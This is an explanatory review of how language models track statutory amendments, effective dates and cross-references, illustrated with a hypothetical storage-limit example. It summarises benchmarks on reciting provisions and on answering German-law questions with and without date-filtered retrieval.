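# How reliably language models track amendments and cross-references in statutes

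## How statutes change, refer to one another and reach a language model

A statute is a written law enacted by a legislature and divided into numbered provisions, such as sections, articles and paragraphs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions about statutes for lawyers, officials and the public. To answer correctly, a model has to find the right provision, in the wording that applies to the facts, and read it together with the other provisions it depends on. This is hard because legislatures rewrite statutes a few words at a time, and because a provision often makes sense only alongside others, sometimes in a different statute.

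A made-up example shows most of the difficulties. Section 4 of a Storage Act allows a licensed business to keep up to 50 kg of any "listed substance", a term defined in section 2 of another law, the Materials Act. The legislature then cuts the limit to 30 kg from 1 July 2026, but businesses licensed before that date keep the 50 kg limit until 31 December 2026. On 15 August 2026 an inspector visits two warehouses and finds 40 kg of a listed substance in each. The warehouse licensed in May is within the law, but the one licensed in July is 10 kg over its limit.

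### Amendments and consolidated texts

An amendment is a legal act that changes the text of an existing statute, usually by stating only the words to replace, add or delete. The one in the example might be a single line: in section 4, for "50 kg" substitute "30 kg". That line doesn't show what section 4 is about. Real amendments are similar. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The first change listed in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reads "in Article 1(2), point (g) is replaced by the following", and is followed by the new wording without the old. Hudson de Martim (2026) therefore concludes in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a critique of legal search systems, that to recover a provision as it stood on a past date, one has to start from the original and apply each later change in order.

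An act that amends another can itself be changed. EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology*, the working rules of the EU's official law database, gives an example in which one regulation corrects a second, which amends a third. The correction to the second takes effect on 27 July 2017, and the change to the third on 1 September 2019. A later act can also alter a provision's scope or meaning without changing its text. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), from the UK National Archives, describes a special annotation for such provisions.

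Few readers want to do this assembly themselves, so they rely on a consolidated text, which is the statute as amended up to a given date. Public bodies produce the best-known ones. Language models have started trying to produce them too, but they make errors. The public versions tend to come late or to lack official force. The EU's Publications Office produces consolidated texts that, EUR-Lex warns, "have no legal effect". Germany's Federal Office of Justice normally takes two to five days, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *European Forum of Official Gazettes*, but its consolidated texts are for information only, and the binding wording is in the Federal Law Gazette. In Britain, the National Archives aim to add an amendment to the text within three months of its coming into force. They also list changes not yet made to the text, but preparing that list typically takes four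 to eight weeks. A change that takes effect at once can therefore be missing from both the text and the list for a while.

The United States Code arranges federal statutes into 54 titles by subject. Congress has enacted 27 of these titles as statutes in their own right. They make up only about a quarter of the Code, according to *Positive Law Codification* (2026), a set of slides from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the House of Representatives office that compiles the Code. The other titles are an official compilation of separate acts. According to the office's web page *Positive Law Codification*, a court will accept their wording as evidence of the law until someone shows that the original act reads differently, and then the original prevails.

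### When a rule takes effect, and when the record shows it

A rule can be published on one date, enter into force on another, begin to apply to people's conduct on a third, and end on a fourth. The AI Act, for example, was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July, according to EUR-Lex. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, its prohibitions applied only from 2 February 2025, its rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025, and most of the rest from 2 August 2026.

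The rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those for employment and education, were also due to apply from that last date. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original deadline. An employer who asked about those duties in early August would have got the wrong answer from any copy of the Act more than a couple of weeks old. A hasty search could also turn up an outdated date in the amending act itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Its opening recital describes the law before the change and gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the rules apply, but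 under the new timetable the last of them apply from 2 August 2028.

In the United States, an act takes effect on the day it is enacted unless the law provides otherwise, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Frequently Asked Questions and Glossary*. In Britain, a provision may be on the statute book for years before a minister appoints the day on which it takes effect.

These dates all concern the rule itself, and the date on which someone enters the change in a database is separate. Database designers call the two *valid time* and *transaction time*, and de Martim argues that legal search systems need both. Suppose the Storage Act amendment lowers the limit in section 4 from 50 kg to 30 kg on 1 July, but the official website doesn't update the section until 20 August. A reader who looks it up on 15 August still finds 50 kg. EUR-Lex also backdates corrections to EU regulations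 to the publication of the original act, so two people who look up a regulation as it stood on the same past day can see different wording if one looks before the correction and the other after it. Checking a model's answer fairly therefore requires both the date of the facts and the date of the copy.

### Which version governs the facts

The applicable version of a provision is the one that governs the facts in question, which may be older than the version in force today. Legal systems generally start from non-retroactivity, meaning that a new rule governs only what happens after it takes effect. This principle is close to absolute in criminal law, because people should not be punished for something that was lawful when they did it, although many systems let a defendant benefit from a later, milder penalty. In other areas, legislatures can make rules retroactive within constitutional limits,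 and courts often apply new rules of procedure to cases already under way. Repeal likewise ends a rule only for future events, so a court that hears the warehouse case in 2028 will still need the law of August 2026.

Non-retroactivity alone would probably not help the May licensee, because keeping 40 kg in a warehouse on 15 August is conduct after the change, whatever the date on the licence. The transitional provision does help. It is a rule on which version of the law governs events, contracts or licences that span an amendment. The amended AI Act has a similar provision. According to the think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers of systems that generate synthetic images, text or sound had until 2 December 2026 to meet the transparency rules of Article 50(2) if their systems were on the market before 2 August. On 15 August 2026, two companies with identical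 products could therefore have different duties, depending on when each had launched its product.

Transitional provisions are easy to lose because they often sit outside the section they qualify, in the amending act or at the end of the statute. In the US Code they may appear in a note under the section. Many of these notes are enacted law, though they look like commentary, and the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* states that an act's placement in a note does not affect its validity. Removing the notes from a dataset therefore removes enacted law.

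### References from one provision to another

A cross-reference points from one provision to another for a definition, condition, exception or amount. "Listed substance" in section 4 of the Storage Act is a cross-reference because section 2 of the Materials Act determines which substances the limit covers. Suppose the legislature adds a solvent to the Materials Act list years after passing the Storage Act. If section 4 refers to the list *as amended from time to time*, it now covers the solvent. If it refers to the list *as it stood* when the Storage Act passed, it does not, and the reader needs the current Storage Act and an old version of the Materials Act. Drafters sometimes state which they mean. If they do not, a general statute on interpretation may supply the default, or a court has to decide.

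The same provision can have different section numbers. Section 401 of the US Social Security Act is section 601 of title 42 of the Code, and the Code's editors change references in the text to match its numbering, as the *Detailed Guide* explains. Legislatures also renumber sections. One section of the title on the armed forces was originally section 137, then became 139 in 1986 and 140 in 1993. A section number that was correct in an old textbook can now refer to a different rule.

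*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) maps the federal statutes and regulations of the United States and Germany at the end of each year from 1998 to 2019 as a network, with sections as points and references as lines. Between 1998 and 2019, German statutes grew from 5.0 to 7.7 million words, and the references among them grew faster, from about 86,400 to 144,600. US statutes grew from 15.2 to 21.4 million words, and their references from 80,100 to 112,100. By 2019, nearly half of all US sections and roughly 65% of German ones, regulations included, were connected to one another within each country, directly or through a chain of references in either direction. Each share had risen by about ten percentage points since 1998.

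These counts are low because the researchers' software detected only references that name a section in a standard format. It missed references to whole chapters and terms that rely on a definition elsewhere without citing it. However, most sections receive few references or none, so the burden on a reader grows more slowly than the totals suggest. Coupette and colleagues also found that the most connected parts of the German network include transitional provisions (a single article of transitional rules for the Civil Code refers to 74 other sections), and that the most connected sections increasingly refer to others. A reader who follows one reference is therefore increasingly likely to find another.

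### Three ways the law reaches a model

The oldest way for statutes to reach a model is through training, in which developers use a vast collection of text that includes statutes alongside judgments, textbooks, news stories and blog posts that quote them. The model retains numerical weights, not a set of dated copies. The collection contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. A model that answers from training alone, without documents or search, is working *closed-book*. If its cutoff falls in early 2026, its training text can only have included the 50 kg limit. A later cutoff helps less than one might expect, because the collection still contains years of old commentary that repeats "50 kg", and hardly any of it carries a note that the figure has changed.

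A user can also put the text of the law into the prompt. The model then has the exact wording, and whoever chose the text is mostly responsible for including the relevant provisions. Someone who pastes in only the current section 4 leaves out both the definition and the transitional provision. The model may detect that something is missing, or it may answer anyway.

In retrieval, software fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Usually, the software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way and fetches the closest passages. De Martim objects that legal correctness does not depend on similarity. The 50 kg and 30 kg versions of section 4 differ by one figure, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and a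 system that does not also filter by date has no principled way to choose between them. De Martim's own example is the Brazilian constitution's list of social rights, to which an amendment added housing in 2000. If a user asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999, a system that holds only the current text will retrieve a genuine article of the constitution but give the wrong answer.

Adding more material does not solve this problem by itself. A collection may contain the original statute and every amendment but no consolidated versions, so the model has to combine them itself. It may instead hold dated snapshots of whole statutes, so a search returns many near-duplicates; an article of the French tax code, for instance, can have many past versions. Or it may contain the complete text and still miss a change of meaning. Brazil's supreme court reversed itself repeatedly between 1991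 and 2019 on whether a convict may be imprisoned before the last appeal, while the wording of the constitutional clause stayed the same. Splitting statutes into passages causes a separate problem. One fragment of the Brazilian constitution consists of the words "religious entities and temples of any cult" and a mention of their charities. The opening of the article lists the public bodies subject to a prohibition, and an item between the opening and the fragment bars them from levying taxes. Without those lines, which may be in another passage, the fragment does not show that it concerns tax exemption.

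De Martim concludes that models used to invent citations outright, whereas with retrieval they tend to cite real law that is out of date or incomplete. Although the mechanism is convincing, the trend is less certain because he reports no measurements of his own and his criticism applies most strongly to systems that run a single similarity search. A model that can run further searches could look up the definition, open the official site and pick the version by date, but only tests can show whether it would.

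### The kinds of error

A model makes a *wrong-version error* when it applies a version of a provision that does not govern the facts. The two warehouses illustrate its two forms. In an *outdated-version error*, the model applies an old version when a newer one governs, for example by treating 40 kg as lawful for the July licensee under the 50 kg limit. In a *newer-version error*, it applies the newer version when an older one governs, for example by treating 40 kg as unlawful for the May licensee under the 30 kg limit. Supplying newer text corrects the outdated-version error, but supplying it without the transitional provision causes the newer-version error.

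| What the model works from | May licence, 40 kg | July licence, 40 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 before the amendment | Lawful (right, by luck) | Lawful (outdated-version error) |
| Section 4 after the amendment | Unlawful (newer-version error) | Unlawful (right, by luck) |
| Amended section 4 and the transitional provision | Lawful (right) | Unlawful (right) |

Half of the answers in the upper two rows are correct, so a model with no knowledge of the transitional provision would get full marks on a test that asked only about July licences. Detecting that the model lacks this knowledge requires both questions in the pair.

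A *missed cross-reference* is a failure to follow a pointer that the answer depends on. Suppose the warehouses hold a cleaning fluid, and the model applies the limit in section 4 without checking the list in section 2 of the Materials Act. If the fluid is not on that list, the limit does not apply to it, and the July licensee has not breached section 4.

A *misattributed provision* is a real rule cited to the wrong place, or a real provision credited with content it does not have. For example, the model might state the 30 kg limit correctly but cite section 2 of the Materials Act, which contains only the definition. The client would get the right advice but could not confirm it from the cited section. An *invented citation* refers to a law, provision or case that does not exist, such as a "section 4A" on temporary storage or a judgment in favour of a warehouse company that never went to court.

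Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A reader who searches for section 4A will find within a minute that it doesn't exist. The same check won't reveal the outdated-version error, because section 4 exists, concerns storage limits, and did once allow 50 kg.

If the question leaves out the date of the licence, the law of August 2026 could allow either 50 kg or 30 kg, depending on that date. The correct response is then *abstention*, in which the model replies that the material does not settle the question and preferably asks for the date.

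## Reciting a provision and finding it by its number

The simplest test of a model's knowledge of a statute is to name a section and ask for its text, or to quote the text and ask for its number. Lawyers do both whenever they check a citation. Models do much worse at either task when they must rely on memory than when the statute is in the prompt and they only have to read it carefully.

### With the statute in the prompt

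When GPT-3 was given section 152 of the US tax code and asked about paragraph (d)(2)(C), it answered from (d)(2)(D). That error partly motivated *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), which tests models on tasks that a new paralegal should get right almost every time. Each prompt contains numbered lines of witness testimony, sections of the US Code, or made-up sections full of nonsense words. The model must then give the text at a citation, the citation for a piece of text, or the place where a section defines a term.

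On the shortest prompts, which fitted within 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments), GPT-4 returned the right text for a US Code citation 93 times out of 100, Claude 2.1 87 times and GPT-3.5-turbo 52 times. The models did better at finding the citation for a given text, scoring 98, 97 and 89 respectively. A 2024 revision added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 97 on the first task and 100 on the second, though its training data may have included the test questions, which had been online since November 2023. Accuracy fell on longer prompts. GPT-4o, also added later, returned the right US Code text 91 times out of 100 on the shortest prompts but only 30 on the longest, which ran to as many as 128,000 tokens.

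Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, which meant training it further on 9,900 examples of these tasks, removed nearly all of these mistakes. Its score rose from 52 to 100 on US Code citations and was at least 98 on every other task. On a separate set of 276 tax questions, which require applying the sections to facts, its accuracy rose only from 54% to 61%.

In one test, Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one detail of a subsection of the US Code, then pasted the section containing it into the prompt and asked for that subsection. If the subsection contained a number, they usually raised or lowered the last number by one. Otherwise they changed a reference from, say, (D) to (A), or swapped "and" for "or", or "shall" for "may". The correct answer was the altered wording in the prompt. Many of the wrong answers were other subsections, but some were the original wording, which the model could only have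 had from training. In 1,000 prompts, GPT-4-turbo gave the original wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison 4 times.

In the warehouse example, a user would paste in the amended section 4, with its limit of 30 kg, and the model would reply that the limit is 50 kg. This is an outdated-version error, made even though the prompt contains the correct text. The rates are low, but a user who has just supplied the new text has little reason to suspect the error. The test may slightly overstate the danger, because the prompt did not mark the change as an amendment and a model might have taken it for a typing error. The result shows that memory can override supplied text, but all four models are several generations old, so it does not establish how often this happens with the models of late 2026.

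### From memory alone

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLAW*, ran the same two tasks closed-book on Chinese law. They collected all 306 national statutes in 424 versions and split them into 64,849 entries, each labelled with the statute, version date, article, paragraph and subparagraph. Chinese judgments often cite the law at that level of detail. In one task, the model received a provision's text and the version it came from, and had to give its number. Credit for the paragraph also required the right article, and credit for the subparagraph required all three to be right. In the other task, the model received the full reference and version date, and had to recite the text.

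None of the ten models did well. Doubao-1.5-Pro found the right article 58.8% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%. Qwen2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1%, and the six American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all scored lower. Accuracy at paragraph level was on average about a third of accuracy at article level. OpenAI's o1 came last, partly because it often replied that it could not tell. Xu and colleagues did not count these replies separately from wrong answers, so o1's score does not show how often it gave a wrong number, which is much more harmful than a refusal to someone about to cite a statute.

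DeepSeek-R1, one of the better models, made several kinds of error when reciting provisions. When asked for article 63 of the road traffic law, it recited all of article 62 first. When asked for the third paragraph of an article on who may bring an administrative lawsuit, it gave the fourth, which covers public prosecutors rather than the successors of dissolved organisations. It correctly recited an article of the advertising law on the duty to stop illegal advertisements, but added the fines from another article. It also invented a rule about people stranded by natural disasters and equipment failure when asked for article 48 of the exit and entry law, which lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China. Most of these answers contain genuine law, so they would look right to a reader who knew the subject but did not check the statute.

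In a more recent test on German law, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (*GPBAM*, 2026) gave 32 models only a provision's identifier, such as "VwGO § 154" for a section of the code of administrative court procedure, and asked for its exact current wording. Half of the 200 provisions were those cited most often in sample solutions to a set of public-law exam cases, and half were those German courts cite most often. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the official wording appears in the answer in the same order, and 100 means a verbatim match. The same models also wrote full essays on the 81 exam cases, again closed-book.

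| Model | Recitation, provisions from exam solutions | Recitation, provisions cited by courts | Exam essays (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.7 | 34.4 | 41.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.1 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.7 | 17.4 | 34.8 |
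| GPT-4o mini | 16.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

Claude Opus 5 came close to reciting the provisions that courts cite most, which no model in the Chinese test could do. Most of the other models fell far short. Only four of the 32 scored above 50 on the provisions from the exam solutions, and half scored below 21, a level that may reflect little more than the stock phrases of German statutes. The OpenAI models tested were all small or open-weight, so the results don't cover the company's strongest ones. The choice of provisions also raises every model's score, because training text repeats the most cited provisions most often.

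A model can also score highly while reciting the wrong version of a provision. If it recited section 4 of the Storage Act perfectly except for "50 kg" instead of "30 kg", it would lose almost no marks.

### Why provision numbers are hard to remember

A section's number is almost unrelated to its content. Someone who understands warehouse regulation could guess roughly what a storage limit says, but could not infer that it is in section 4. Nearly every statute has a section 4, so "section 4" appears in training text next to thousands of unrelated rules, and the model has to connect it to the right statute each time. When a section is renumbered, existing textbooks and judgments still pair the provision with its old number.

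A section can also keep its number while its text changes. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court considered whether a woman could inherit her late sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. She lost because the version of section 77 *quater* then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A version enacted in 2015 does list them, under the same number. The case comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which turned 1,670 Thai court decisions into questions and gave 13 open-weight models either the text in force at the time of each decision or the current text. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the models scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 for answer quality when given the current text. Their scores for citing the right sections did not reflect the difference, because the section numbers were right in both cases.

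Rarely cited laws seem to be harder still. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that several models mentioned in exam essays. OpenAI's o3, given no examples or legal texts, got 34.7% of its mentions wrong. Across the models, the code of criminal procedure had the fewest mentions of any subject and the highest share of false ones, 41.4%.

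When a model misremembers a provision's number, it usually cites another real provision. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a catalogue of errors by legal AI systems, illustrates this with China's Civil Code, which ends at article 1260. A citation to article 1300 is invented, but any whole number from 1 to 1260 matches a real article. One of the catalogue's examples is a claim that article 1062 governs a married couple's joint debts, when it governs their joint property. Checking that the article exists will not catch this kind of error, called a misattributed provision.

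Models cite the wrong law or provision far more often than they invent one, at least in Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 closed-book questions to 15 models and examined the 5,140 numbered citations in the answers. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to the wrong law or provision, and 1.6% pointed to something that does not exist. A language model, which Manrique and colleagues had checked against human experts, graded the answers. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model.

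Newer models may have nearly stopped inventing provisions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the sections of Thai law cited by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra did not exist. Invented citations still turn up in court filings. A low rate of invention is also weak evidence that the existing provisions that models cite are the right ones.

### Whether recall matters when a model can look things up

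One could object that a model's recall of statutes doesn't matter, because people look up section 4 rather than memorise it, and a model with a search tool can do the same.

The objection is largely correct for the literal task. In the Japanese study, supplying the relevant law lowered every model's rate of false mentions. *GRACE* (2026) tested two small models, of about four billion parameters, on Canadian law. Without the statute's text, both produced many more quotations that had no source in it, and they cited only 9.8% and 16.5% of the sections that the reference answers relied on. In the Thai benchmark, only five open-weight models could recall any Thai law without a search tool. With one, 27 of the 33 models tested did better and six did worse.

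Looking up a provision, however, requires knowing which one to look for. The German exam cases are designed to make this difficult. On average, the facts of a case mention four provisions, while the sample solution cites 52. Zubaer and colleagues tried several ways of finding the missing ones automatically. A search that combined similarity of meaning with shared keywords found only 3.5% of them in its ten results. They then had a language model name provisions that might be relevant and fetched those by their exact numbers. This found 9.0%, though it did slightly worse on Bavarian state law. Ten results could have covered at most about 19%. The difference is probably due to vocabulary, since lawyers discuss such cases in terms of doctrines that statutes rarely name. A model that can recall which provision number goes with which doctrine avoids this problem, so recalling numbers is useful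 even in a system that never has to recite a provision.

Finding the text did not improve the essays much, either. The share of relevant provisions found varied nearly threefold across the eight search methods, but no model gained more than 4.1 points out of 100. When Zubaer and colleagues gave the models the full text of almost every provision that the solution cited, scores rose by 2 to 6 points, and no model cited even half of the provisions it received. In a further test on three of the models, a list of the same provisions without their wording made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the text.

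Closed-book recitation, by contrast, correlated strongly with essay quality. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between essay scores and recitation of the exam provisions was 0.92, where 1 would mean both ranked the models in the same order. It was still 0.75 after adjusting for a general index of model ability. Mistral Large, for example, ranks low on the general index but recited better than any other open-weight model and came fifth for its essays.

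A model that has seen a provision often enough to recite it has probably also seen many courts and textbooks apply it, and seeing it applied may be what helps, so we can't conclude that memorising statutes makes a model better at legal work. Three LLM judges marked the essays without any human grades, and longer essays tended to score higher. The seven models that received the statutes were all open-weight, so the experiment does not show how much Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash would gain from them. The Chinese results also suggest that recalling statutes well does not ensure good legal analysis. Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best at both recitation and finding articles, came seventh of ten when Xu and colleagues asked the models to analyse 254 court cases, while GPT-4.1, which had recalled far less, came fourth.

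A web search can also lead a model to an outdated provision with the right number. Xu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, with web search switched on, for article 82 of China's Securities Law as of 31 August 2014, when it forbade trading securities with misappropriated public funds. The model returned a provision on what a company must report before a takeover bid. That had been article 82 in 1998, but a 2005 revision moved it to article 89. The model's reasoning included the web page's date, December 1998, but the model still accepted the page because two others seemed to agree. This is a single example from an early-2025 system, but the mistake does not depend on poor memory or a failed search. A date filter would have excluded the old text, and researchers have since measured how much such a filter helps on questions of German law.

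## German law questions whose answers changed with an amendment

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, put 312 questions about German federal law to five models, with and without a filter that admits only the versions of a statute in force on the date of the facts. Each question describes a short case whose outcome depends on which version applies. In 115 of them, the facts come after an amendment too recent to be in the models' training data, so a model that relies on memory will tend to apply the outdated version. In another 113, the facts come before an amendment, and a model may wrongly apply the newer version. The remaining 84 also concern older law, but answering them requires several provisions.

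### From two versions of a section to a question

Germany has no official, machine-readable archive of past consolidated versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website that records when each version of a section was in force. They drew on the civil, commercial and building codes, the code of criminal procedure, and two tax statutes. Software picked an amended section at random and gave its old and new wording to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which assessed whether the amendment had changed anything of substance, such as a deadline, an amount or a duty. If it had, Gemini wrote a case and a reference answer, with a date that made only one version applicable. For questions on several provisions, Gemini picked related sections from the statute's table of contents, wrote a question on their current wording, and then moved the facts back to a time when at least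 one of those sections read differently.

Random selection kept the set from consisting mostly of well-known textbook cases, which models have probably seen many times. It also produced many unusable questions. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 questions and kept 312. They rejected questions if the amendment was merely editorial, if both versions led to the same result, if the case raised several separate issues, or if Gemini had got the law wrong.

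One of the surviving questions concerns a tenant who receives notice on 10 February 2025, cannot find another home, and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it is not a signed letter. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required such objections to be "schriftlich", or in writing, which in German law means with a handwritten signature. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to reduce bureaucracy, replaced that word with "in Textform". Since 1 January 2025, as the legal publisher Haufe explains, text form has been enough. It requires only a legible declaration that names its sender and can be kept, so the email is valid, although it would not have been before the amendment.

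One question from the set on several provisions requires an older version of the law, and the only clue is the date. On 10 March 2020 an auditor approves a company's accounts after negligently missing serious irregularities, and the company later loses €1.2 million. Section 323 of the Commercial Code then capped an auditor's liability for negligence at €1 million, so the company can't recover the other €200,000. The cap for a company of this kind is now €1.5 million, which would cover the whole loss. The answer also relies on sections about the duty to have accounts audited, how to conduct an audit, and when an auditor must qualify or refuse an opinion.

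### Four ways of answering

Prior and colleagues gave the post-cutoff questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data end before 1 November 2024. They gave the questions on older law to three models that were among the best at the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered closed-book, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval. For web search, the OpenAI and Anthropic models could use their own search tools but did not have to. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no such tool, so a script ran a Google search and pasted the snippets into its prompt.

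Both retrieval methods first use a simple pattern-matching rule to extract the date of the facts from the question. The software then discards every version of a section that was not in force on that date, so the model never has to choose between versions, and the model names the statute it needs. One method then uses embeddings to find the six passages closest in meaning to the question and supplies the full sections they come from. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose the sections. In the tenant's case, both methods could fetch only the 2025 wording of section 574b.

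The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. It gave four scores between 0 and 1, one each for the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited, and the version of the law applied.

### What the date filter achieved

Prior and colleagues report both the mean score and the share of answers with perfect scores. These can differ widely because partly correct reasoning raises the mean but not the share.

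On the post-cutoff questions, both retrieval methods had mean scores between 0.78 and 0.88 on all four criteria. Mean scores for web search ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. In the closed-book setting, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.18 to 0.21 for reasoning and version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.08 to 0.11. Instead of mean scores, each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome, followed by the percentage with fully correct reasoning.

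| Questions and model | Closed-book | Web search | Dated retrieval, table of contents | Dated retrieval, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff (115) | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 3 | 83 / 46 | 83 / 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 / 0 | 63 / 17 | 83 / 50 | 87 / 51 |
| Older law, one provision (113) | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 / 12 | 47 / 26 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 4 | 64 / 42 | 81 / 49 | 79 / 53 |
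| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 / 4 | 40 / 5 | 44 / 26 | 50 / 34 |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 / 5 | 39 / 8 | 62 / 29 | 57 / 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 0 | 64 / 32 | 79 / 37 | 74 / 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27 / 0 | 30 / 1 | 45 / 12 | 39 / 7 |

Dated retrieval roughly doubled GPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes on recent amendments and more than tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Whether the system searched by embeddings or by the table of contents made no statistically significant difference on these questions. Prior and colleagues think this suggests that retrieving text from the right period matters more than the search method.

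The models still made many errors with retrieval, though. At least a third of GPT-5.1's answers with dated retrieval had the right outcome but reasoning that the judge marked down. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the least. It decided no more than half of the older cases correctly even when its prompt contained only law from the right period, so a date filter does not make up for a model's difficulty in choosing or applying the sections.

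The comparison also combines two changes, since dated retrieval gives the model the text of the statute, which it lacks closed-book, and selects the version for the right date. To separate the two, Prior and colleagues switched off the date filter for some questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figures, so the size of the filter's own contribution is unknown.

All five models are older than those of late 2026, but this probably has little effect on the closed-book result for amendments after the cutoff. A newer model may well have learned that a tenant can object by email, but its training data will likewise lack any changes the legislature makes after its own cutoff.

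### Lucky outcomes and refusals

The tenant's and the auditor's questions both have yes-or-no answers. The auditor's asks whether the company can recover the full €1.2 million. Prior and colleagues point out that guessing would get about half of such questions right. GPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right closed-book, which is therefore weak evidence that it knew any of the amendments.

The reviewers had removed questions on which both versions of the law gave the same result, so a model that consistently applied the old wording would get every yes-or-no question wrong and do even worse than one that guessed. GPT-5.1 got the version of the law fully right in only 14% of its answers. At least 26% of its answers had the right outcome without a fully correct version. For example, a model could call the tenant's email valid on the mistaken basis that an ordinary email had always counted as "in writing".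 It would get full marks for the outcome but give wrong advice about an email sent in 2023.

The closed-book instructions made the models look somewhat worse than they were. Under them, each model had to rely solely on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. A model that followed these instructions literally would have refused every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 22 of the 115 post-cutoff questions and GPT-5.1 refused none, so part of the gap between them reflects how strictly they followed the prompt. If refusals earned no credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of right outcomes rises from 24% of all questions to 30% of those it answered. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions on a single older provision, and its share rises from 35% to 45% on the same basis. Both models remain far below the results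 with dated retrieval.

With retrieval, a refusal can be the right response, because the search may have missed a section needed for the answer. GPT-5.2 refused 20 of the 84 questions on several provisions when it was given text selected using embeddings, compared with 3 when it worked closed-book. Scores were usually only modestly lower on questions about several provisions than on questions about one, and the only statistically significant decline in mean outcome scores was GPT-5.2's with embeddings, from 0.73 to 0.60. Among the questions it answered, its share of correct outcomes fell only from about 80% to 75%, again assuming that refusals earned nothing. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from abstention rather than wrong answers. A lawyer would usually prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, but the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining.

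Gemini both wrote the reference answers and graded against them, but this is a smaller concern. No Gemini model was among those tested, so Gemini was not grading answers from related models. A legal expert also independently scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The expert's scores and Gemini's had a correlation of 0.85 and differed on average by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.75 overall, 0.86 for outcomes and only 0.55 for the provisions cited. It was also lower for closed-book and web answers (0.59 to 0.64) than for answers with dated retrieval (0.73 to 0.81). The scores for closed-book and web answers are therefore less certain, although the gaps between closed-book answers and dated retrieval are mostly too wide for grading errors to explain.

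### Why web search did worse on older law

Web search reduced the need for a special archive with Claude Opus 4.5, raising the share of correct outcomes on a single older provision from 35% to 64%, and of fully correct versions from 15% to 63%. With GPT-5.2, it slightly lowered the share of correct outcomes, though the version and the reasoning were right more often. DeepSeek-V3.2, which received only snippets and could not follow them up, hardly improved.

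With web search, scores were also higher when the facts were more recent. The questions on older law have dates from March 2005 to June 2024, and Prior and colleagues divided them at the midpoint, 30 October 2014. Mean outcome scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for the later cases. In the other settings, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

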